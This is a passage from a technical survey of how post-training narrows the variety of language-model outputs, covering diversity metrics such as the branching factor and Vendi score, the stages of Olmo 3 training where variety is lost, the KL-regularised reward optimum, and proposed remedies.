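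*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. The team labelled 1,000 pairs by hand to train a classifier to apply this rule. It agreed with their labels on 79% of 100 further pairs, although an appendix gives the figure as 71%.

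A count of different responses can also include nonsense. Qiu and colleagues cite a finding by Shypula and colleagues (2025) that lower overall variety does not necessarily mean less variety among high-quality responses.

### The branching factor

One measure avoids judging meaning by treating every token sequence as a separate response. Suppose the responses $y$ to a prompt are $N$ tokens long, with entropy $H = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$. If $W$ responses were equally likely, $H$ would be $\log W$, so $e^H$ is an effective number of responses. A tree that offers $B$ equally likely tokens at every step has $B^N$ complete paths. Setting $B^N = e^H$ gives

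$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) calls $B$ the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the branching factor is 2.3, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.6.

Nobody can sum over every possible response. But the total entropy equals the sum of the next-token entropies along a response, averaged over responses, so a sample is enough for an estimate. Yang and colleagues draw $M$ responses and compute

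$$\hat B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{E_i}{N_i}\Big),$$

where $N_i$ is the length of response $i$. For short responses, $E_i$ is the sum of the next-token entropies. Above a threshold, which they suggest setting between 20 and 50 tokens, $E_i$ is $-\log P(y_i)$, which requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose.

This shortcut works because a chosen token's $-\log p$ differs from the entropy at that step by an amount that averages zero, whatever tokens came before. The differences at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Dividing by each response's own length also makes a three-word refusal count as much as a long story.

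A plain average of $-\log P$ over sampled responses is unbiased, but with few samples it usually comes out too low, because much of the entropy can come from rare responses. Suppose a model gives one fixed answer 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of $e^{200}$ equally likely texts. The true entropy is about 2.1. About 90% of samples of ten responses contain only the fixed answer and give an estimate of 0.01, while most of the others contain one rare text and give about 20.

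In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimate rose steadily as Yang and colleagues increased the number of responses from 4 to 64. They warn against using the plain average for long responses, but their shortcut for that case is the same quantity, so it has the same weakness. They recommend treating the absolute values as lower bounds and trusting ratios between models more. Even the ratio of a base model's estimate to its post-trained version's may be too low, because the base model probably has more rare responses that sampling misses.

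### Narrowing after post-training and within a response

Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 50 responses per prompt, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. It was typically two to five times lower in post-trained models than in their base models. At the start of a response, it could be ten times lower, falling from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

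However, the gap depends on the settings. On science and maths questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its post-trained version. Comparisons between model families are also unreliable, because the branching factor depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Splitting every token in two would double $N$ and reduce $B$ to its square root without changing the responses.

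The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, even when the prompt is a random string. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, so a model's own earlier text seems to narrow its later choices.

A few words in the style of an assistant can similarly narrow the range of responses a base model gives. In another experiment, the base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly, though more slowly on exam questions.

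Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow paths already exist in the base model and that post-training steers it towards them. The experiment supports this but doesn't settle it, because the small model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, and any definite word there might have had some of the same effect. Supplying words in a different style would test this.

### The Vendi score

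The Vendi score measures the variety of a sample and takes account of how similar the responses are. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, the researcher fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of responses, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to one, and the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

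This is the formula for effective rank, applied to similarities between responses.

Suppose 16 responses are split evenly between two unrelated answers. The table then contains two blocks of ones, each with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 8. Dividing by 16 gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 2. If 15 responses are the same and one is unrelated, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.9375 and 0.0625, and the score is about 1.26. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the score's range as 1, when all the responses are identical, to the number of samples $n$, when they are all unrelated.

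*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give more or less weight to rare answers. For the 15 to 1 split, the measure that ignores frequency gives 2, while the one that uses the participation ratio's formula gives 1.13.

The choice of similarity function matters even more. Sixteen answers score 16 if every pair has a similarity of 0, but only 3.9 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. Embeddings often give similarities that high for answers to the same prompt, even when the answers express different ideas.

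The branching factor and the Vendi score can rank two models in opposite orders. A branching factor of 1.2 over 50 tokens gives $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, effective token sequences. If these are all paraphrases of one sentence, a Vendi score based on meaning would be close to 1. Another model might start with one of 16 equally likely words, each of which leads to a fixed 50-token story unrelated to the others. Its branching factor would be lower, at $16^{1/50}$, or about 1.06, but its Vendi score would approach 16 in a large sample.

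### Variety within one model

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that invite different answers, 100 of them written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from 20 models at a temperature of 1 and counted the different ones. They also computed a utility score,

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i,$$

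where $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale of 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the response is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience $p$, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another response.

| Model | Different responses out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
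| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models gave more varied responses than larger ones from the same family. But Llama 3.2 1B had low utility, so much of its variety had little value.

The classifier's errors make the lowest counts hard to interpret. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs at random, ten equivalent responses would form about two groups on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.76 suggests that errors on near-identical responses are rarer than this. Still, a score near two doesn't show that a model gives two different answers.

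Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they wrote, and their answers varied more than those from any of three leading models, each sampled eight times. But this compares a group of people with a single model, and one person answering the same question eight times might also repeat an answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each of 25 models for each of 100 real open-ended requests and compared them using embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Even at a temperature of 2, with a filter that removed very unlikely tokens, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Random pairs from the whole pool of responses had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

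Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their similarity is a very low baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on the method for separating ideas. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* also acknowledges that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

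Some repetition remains after this correction, because the 61.2% is two to three times the rate for different ideas. That ratio is uncertain because the text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the matching figure's caption refers to averages for each request. Newer models are no more varied on this measure. Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

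Neither study has a matched set of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Similarity between models

The average similarity between responses from two different models in *Artificial Hivemind* ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 responses to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if models were indistinguishable.

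The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compares time to, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the original responses and weaving in 3.3%. In their own sample from 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. The effective number of metaphors in that sample was 6.2, or 1.9 when they excluded responses that offered several metaphors.

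One-word answers can be compared by exact matching, which avoids the problems with embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

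The one-word limit does not cause this agreement, since "oak" was just as dominant without it. Word frequency does not explain it either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh had human data.

Parikh scores each model by the average of $-\log_2 q$ over its answers, where $q$ is the fraction of the other models' answers that match a given answer, with a small adjustment for answers nobody else gave. A lower score means a more conventional model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional over successive releases, while Claude's earlier trend reversed in its fifth generation. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98.

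Longer responses leave more room for models to differ in style. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 prompts, using 25 measures of similarity. For each measure they computed

$$\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}},$$

where the three terms are the average distances between random responses, between different models' responses to the same prompt, and between one model's responses to the same prompt. A value of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. The value was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.341 for shared word sequences and 0.115 for the way responses open. Models therefore say similar things in different words.

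In five families of open models released from 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. This is compatible with Parikh's results, because models can agree more on the content of an answer while their wording and formatting diverge. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) studied 23 models and found convergence in most of 13 languages, not only in English.

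### Temperature, prompt wording and sample size

Raising the temperature often changes a post-trained model's responses less than its base model's, because the post-trained model has fewer plausible alternatives to choose from. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding the least likely tokens, accuracy on science and maths questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the post-trained version. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less robust than the post-trained 70B model, with accuracy falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

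Some models look unconventional largely because of random sampling. Under greedy decoding, Phi-4's score in Parikh's census dropped by two bits, and most of the other high scorers also moved towards the common answers.

Rewording a prompt can raise one measure of variety and barely change another. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, for 12 topics. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the participation ratio of the pooled embeddings from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas, as judged by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that the judge could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the judge could classify fewer responses to the reworded prompts, so the comparison of ideas is uncertain.

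Zhang and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing the prompt or asking for unusual answers increased variety only slightly. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one increased it much more, bringing all three models they tested roughly level with the human group, so these models could give varied answers that they rarely gave by default. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring structured output reduces variety.

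Training can increase the variety that a prompt brings out. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give different answers when the prompt assigned it different numbered roles, by rewarding good answers that differed from the others. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original model named 18 different shades and the trained one named 40.

A small sample usually misses some of the responses a model can give. A model with 100 equally likely answers would give, on average, about 9.6 different answers in ten draws and 39.5 in fifty. If a model gives an unusual answer one time in 16 and the same usual answer otherwise, about 36% of samples of 16 will contain only the usual answer and have a Vendi score of exactly 1. Studies that compare models should therefore draw the same number of responses from each and repeat the count at several sample sizes. If the count is still rising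 at the largest size, it is only a lower bound.

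## Finding which stage of training reduces variety, and why

Comparing a base model with its final post-trained version shows how much variety post-training removed, but not which stage removed it. To find the stage, a researcher also has to sample from the checkpoints in between, using the same prompts and sampling settings for every checkpoint. This is possible with Olmo 3, whose intermediate checkpoints and training data are public.

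### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. Three training routes start from the same base model:

- The Think route begins with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, which came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, then RLVR.
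- The Instruct route starts from Think's SFT checkpoint. It adds SFT on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from several sources including three GPT models, and then its own DPO and RLVR.
- The RL-Zero route, which skips SFT and DPO, has six versions with different rewards and lengths of training.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, maths, common misconceptions, instruction following, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers deleted any written reasoning before comparing the answers. They measured variety mainly by the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. They also computed Vendi scores from the same embeddings, counted distinct word sequences, and checked whether answers implied or contradicted one another.

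Using the same settings for every model slightly understates the losses. The base model's average distance was 0.368 with the settings its developers recommend, compared with 0.323 with the shared settings.

### The loss at each stage

The table shows how much each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
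|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same three methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages, so no method has a fixed effect. The figure for Instruct's SFT compares the checkpoint with the base model, but Instruct started from a Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's own SFT therefore raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues think it did so because the SFT examples came from more sources.

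A late stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that Instruct still had, or 37%, and 4 of Think's 38 points, or 11%. The two routes therefore differ less than they appear to in the table, but they still differ. Individual tasks can also differ from the average. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Instruct lost 39% at SFT, regained 21% at DPO and lost 37% in reinforcement learning.

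The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Sixteen answers that all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another also score 1.8, so this score does not necessarily mean that a model gives about two kinds of answer. The models lost variety in meaning rather than wording. In stories, Think scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but its average embedding distance was 0.20, compared with 0.54.

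RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most versions of RL-Zero learned little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A version trained longer on code did learn a lot, solving 66.5% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with under 20% for the base model. Its programs were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, but the average distance between its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. Those averages cover different problems, since each model solved a different set, but they suggest that reinforcement learning from the base model can also reduce the variety of correct answers when it works.

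### Switching off the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before answering and Instruct does not, so the format could cause some of the difference. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave Think an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task.

Their figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The three summary tasks are different. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose the model's summary over a reference summary.

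| Summary task | Distance, base | Distance, Think | Distance, no reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

When summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR, the model regained most of the lost variety, but its summaries became much worse, so the extra variety may mostly be different kinds of bad summary. Think's training always included reasoning, so an empty reasoning section is also an unusual input. For most tasks, the test supports the claim that training built the narrowing into the weights, but it is inconclusive for summaries.

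### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model's responses become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which does not harm its users. To separate this effect from the narrowing of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the average distance $D_a$ between all responses to a prompt and the average distance $D_c$ between only the correct ones.

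On GSM8K, $D_a$ fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think. $D_c$, which counts only correct responses, fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. The fall in $D_c$ is about 70% of the fall in $D_a$, and the other 30% comes from removing errors.

The researchers report that narrowing among correct responses accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval (a test of following exact instructions), 57% to 64% on maths, 38% on MBPP (short Python programs) and under 10% on HumanEval. These shares don't quite match the averages in their appendix, which give about 65% for Think on MBPP, so the order of the tasks is more reliable than the exact shares. $D_c$ requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, so the base model's figure leaves out problems it solved less than twice, many of which Think could solve.

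Less varied models gain less from answering repeatedly and taking the most common answer. RL-Zero-Math and Think without reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 percentage points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for Think, whose correct responses were half as varied. The researchers attribute the gain to variety among correct responses, but it more likely comes from wrong answers that disagree with one another, because the vote counts only final answers and all the correct ones agree.

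### Limits of the Olmo comparison

The design cannot isolate the effect of the SFT data. Instruct's examples came from more sources than Think's, but they also covered different skills and left out the reasoning. Instruct also starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, so no checkpoint shows what its broader data would have done to the base model. A cleaner experiment would train separate copies of the base model on answers to the same prompts from one, two or ten teachers.

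The stages always come in the same order, so we can't tell what DPO would remove if it came first. Each stage also has only one training run, so changes of 4 or 5 points could be normal variation between runs.

All the models have 7 billion parameters, and the loss of variety seems to depend on size. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories, and used a judge model to label features such as location and genre. The stories became more varied with size among base models but less varied among post-trained ones. A larger Olmo might therefore lose more variety than the table shows.

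Results from other models also differ on which stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The Olmo results are best read as evidence that variety can be lost at different stages, not that SFT is usually the cause.

### Why SFT copies the variety of its data

SFT raises the probability of its example responses, so with enough data, a flexible model approaches the distribution those examples came from. If the examples are less varied than the base model's own responses, fitting them better reduces variety. In training runs by Springer and colleagues, models that fitted the post-training data better gave less varied responses, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

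SFT can also increase variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the collision probability, $C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2$, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same. They divided the model's collision probability by that of the people it was meant to imitate, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as they do. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four were close to 1.

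They also prove a bound. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its target well enough must therefore have nearly the same variety as the target, whether the target is narrow or broad. This explains how more SFT data can reduce variety in one study and increase it in another.

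It also plausibly explains the Olmo results, since two teachers probably cover fewer kinds of answer than the base model does, and a wider set of sources would restore some of the missing kinds. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one habit, an open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

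### The optimum of reward training

Training on rewards can narrow responses even without narrow examples. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

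where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\big(\pi_0(y)e^{\beta r(y)}\big)-\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

The quantity $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$ becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its sum over all responses, $Z$. Calling that distribution $\pi^*$, we get

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

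The first term of $J$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. If response $a$ earns $D$ more reward than response $b$, dividing their probabilities cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{\beta D}.$$

A reward gap of $D$ therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by $e^{\beta D}$. With a gap of 0.2, the factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 10 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 50. If the two responses started out equally likely, the lower-reward response would keep 12% of their combined probability when $\beta$ is 10 and 0.005% when $\beta$ is 50.

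Papers define $\beta$ differently. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it as above, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here. With a weight of 0.001, which the second paper describes as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about $10^{43}$. The paper concludes that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set.

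A response whose odds have fallen by a factor of $10^{43}$ will in practice never be sampled, even though its probability is not zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, but its argument, that the exponential is never zero, shows only that every response remains possible.

The formula also applies to DPO, which fits the same optimum directly to preference pairs. DPO assumes that if people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $p$, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training therefore multiplies the model's odds of producing $a$ rather than $b$ by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^\beta$. When 60% of people prefer $a$ and $\beta$ is 10, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a mild majority preference becomes near-certainty.

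In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so $D$ is zero and their relative odds don't change. If a model correctly solves a problem by algebra 95% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, the optimum keeps that 19 to 1 ratio however weak the penalty is.

In practice, training can narrow the range of correct answers further. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model equally for writing 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, it ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it already favoured. This is more extreme than the optimum, unless the model almost never wrote 2 before training. The likely reason is chance, since an answer that happens to appear less often in a batch receives less reinforcement, and a weak penalty does little to restore it.

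The theory fits Olmo 3 less well because the model's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Without one, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to concentrate probability this way, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. Yet Think's variety rose slightly at this stage. Training moves towards the optimum, but a run of limited length can stop well short of it.

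### Familiar text and chat templates

Rewards can favour common responses for reasons unrelated to quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the collapse in diversity to "typicality bias", the tendency of people who compare responses to prefer familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues note that this preference appears even between equally correct responses, so a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce it.

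The formula for the optimum shows how much the bias could matter. Suppose the reward is a true measure of quality, $q(y)$, plus a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$. Then

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta q(y)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the exponent on $\pi_0$ is 2, so odds of 10 to 1 between two equally good responses become 100 to 1. This is the same as halving the temperature for complete responses.

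Using models to compare responses would not remove typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that judge models prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Its own main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge. Typicality bias could therefore contribute to the losses at the DPO stage, but it can't directly explain the much larger loss in Think's SFT, which used no preference pairs.

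The chat template, the set of markers that shows the model where each speaker's turn begins and ends, also affects variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers significantly narrow what post-trained models write in tasks such as completing a story, even at high temperatures. The template narrows responses because the model has learned from its training data to associate it with a certain kind of answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning but did not test removing the template, so some of the loss of variety they measured could depend on the template.

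### Remedies in the data, the objective and the prompt

Some remedies change the data. Springer and colleagues put a short annotation before each pretraining document, listing features such as its topic and the people in it. They also annotate the SFT examples but do not train the model to predict these annotations, so it learns how to write about a subject without learning which subjects to choose. When used, the model writes an annotation and then a response that matches it. At best, the collapse in variety was a sixth as large as under ordinary SFT. With a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between post-trained and base models.

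The researchers report that response quality matched that of ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data, so they cannot simply add the method to a finished model. Training on the responses may also alter the model's choice of subjects, because it changes weights that the model also uses to write annotations.

Other remedies change the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, called MARA, picks one good response $z$ as an anchor and replaces the reward of every response above a quality threshold with

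$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the optimum makes $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta\bar r(y)}$ equal to $\pi_0(z)e^{\beta r(z)}$ for every good response, so all of them become equally likely.

In a test on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, one version of MARA raised the average number of distinct responses from 3.88 under an ordinary method to 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Quality doesn't seem to have suffered, since the score from the reward model used in training fell only slightly, from 15.56 to 15.33, and the score from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.60. But embedding-based variety was about the same with MARA (0.193) as with the ordinary method (0.192), and both were below the original model's 0.220. One reason may be that MARA equalises probability across strings rather than across ideas. If one idea has a thousand good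 wordings and another has ten, the first idea still gets a hundred times the probability.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two responses with rewards of 1 and 0.8 would then appear in a ratio of 5 to 4. The risk is that poor responses also keep probability in proportion to their rewards, so a thousand responses with a reward of 0.1 each would together be more likely than the two good ones combined.

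The role-based training in *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards variety only in responses that pass a quality threshold. It raised the average embedding distance to 0.482 on the paper's tests of variety, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, a form of DPO that favours good responses that are unusual. Average accuracy on general tests was also 7 percentage points higher than with DivPO.

Some remedies change the prompt and leave the model's weights as they are. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that this gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Their result counts against the view of Karouzos and colleagues, based on switching off reasoning, that changes made when the model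 is used cannot solve the problem alone.

But prompting seems to recover only part of the variety. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories in one conversation made post-trained models more varied, but still less varied than their base models. Other prompting methods may not help at all. In the colour-naming test from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the untrained model produced 16 different shades when it generated a random string first, and 18 when it did not.

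## Telling a narrow default from a lost ability

A model that gives the same kind of answer by default may still be able to give others. Asking for several responses at once brings back some of the variety that post-training removes from a model's default behaviour. To find out whether training removed an ability or only changed the default, researchers have to ask for the missing behaviour directly.

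In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a narrow default from a lost ability in value judgements. They call it "default collapse" when a model's responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and "steerability loss" when explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. Either can occur without the other. An assistant that suggests meat recipes by default, but switches when it learns that the user is vegan, has a narrow default and good steerability.

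### Three tests of the same question

The questions come from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable answers each. The answers represent opposite ends, or poles, of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how well someone tolerates uncertainty. The model faces three tests on each question:

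- **Default:** the prompt asks which option the model would choose and mentions no perspective.
- **Steering:** the prompt describes one pole as a principle and tells the model to follow it without exception.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one pole and asks which option fits it better, whatever the model's own preference.

The model answers A or B, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. A question passes the steering or recognition test only if the model gets it right for both poles. About 25% of questions would therefore pass if the model guessed randomly, and none would pass if it always chose the same option.

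### Training towards one pole

Dierking and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one pole's answers. They trained a separate copy for each pole of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. They held out all questions about work and family and a third of the others. The table shows Llama-3.1's average percentages on these held-out questions. The last row is for a later experiment, described below.

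| Stage | Chooses trained pole by default | Passes steering | Passes recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After SFT | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After further training on recognition | 90 | 95 | 94 |

On work and family questions, the SFT models chose the trained pole 99% of the time and passed about 1% of steering tests. They had therefore learned a preference that applied to new topics.

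The default shifted before the ability to argue for the opposite pole fell much. This is easiest to see in the answers the models wrote in their own words, which a judge model rated from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. Llama's default moved from 4.00 to 5.54 towards the trained pole in the first 48 of at least 1,314 updates, and ended at 6.09. When told to argue for the opposite pole, Llama scored 6.28 for compliance before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end.

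The DPO results on GPT-4.1 mini show that the default is a poor guide to steerability. The researchers varied $\beta$, which has the same meaning as in the KL-regularised optimum, so a larger value lets training move the model further. Default collapse was almost complete at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta=0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta=20$.

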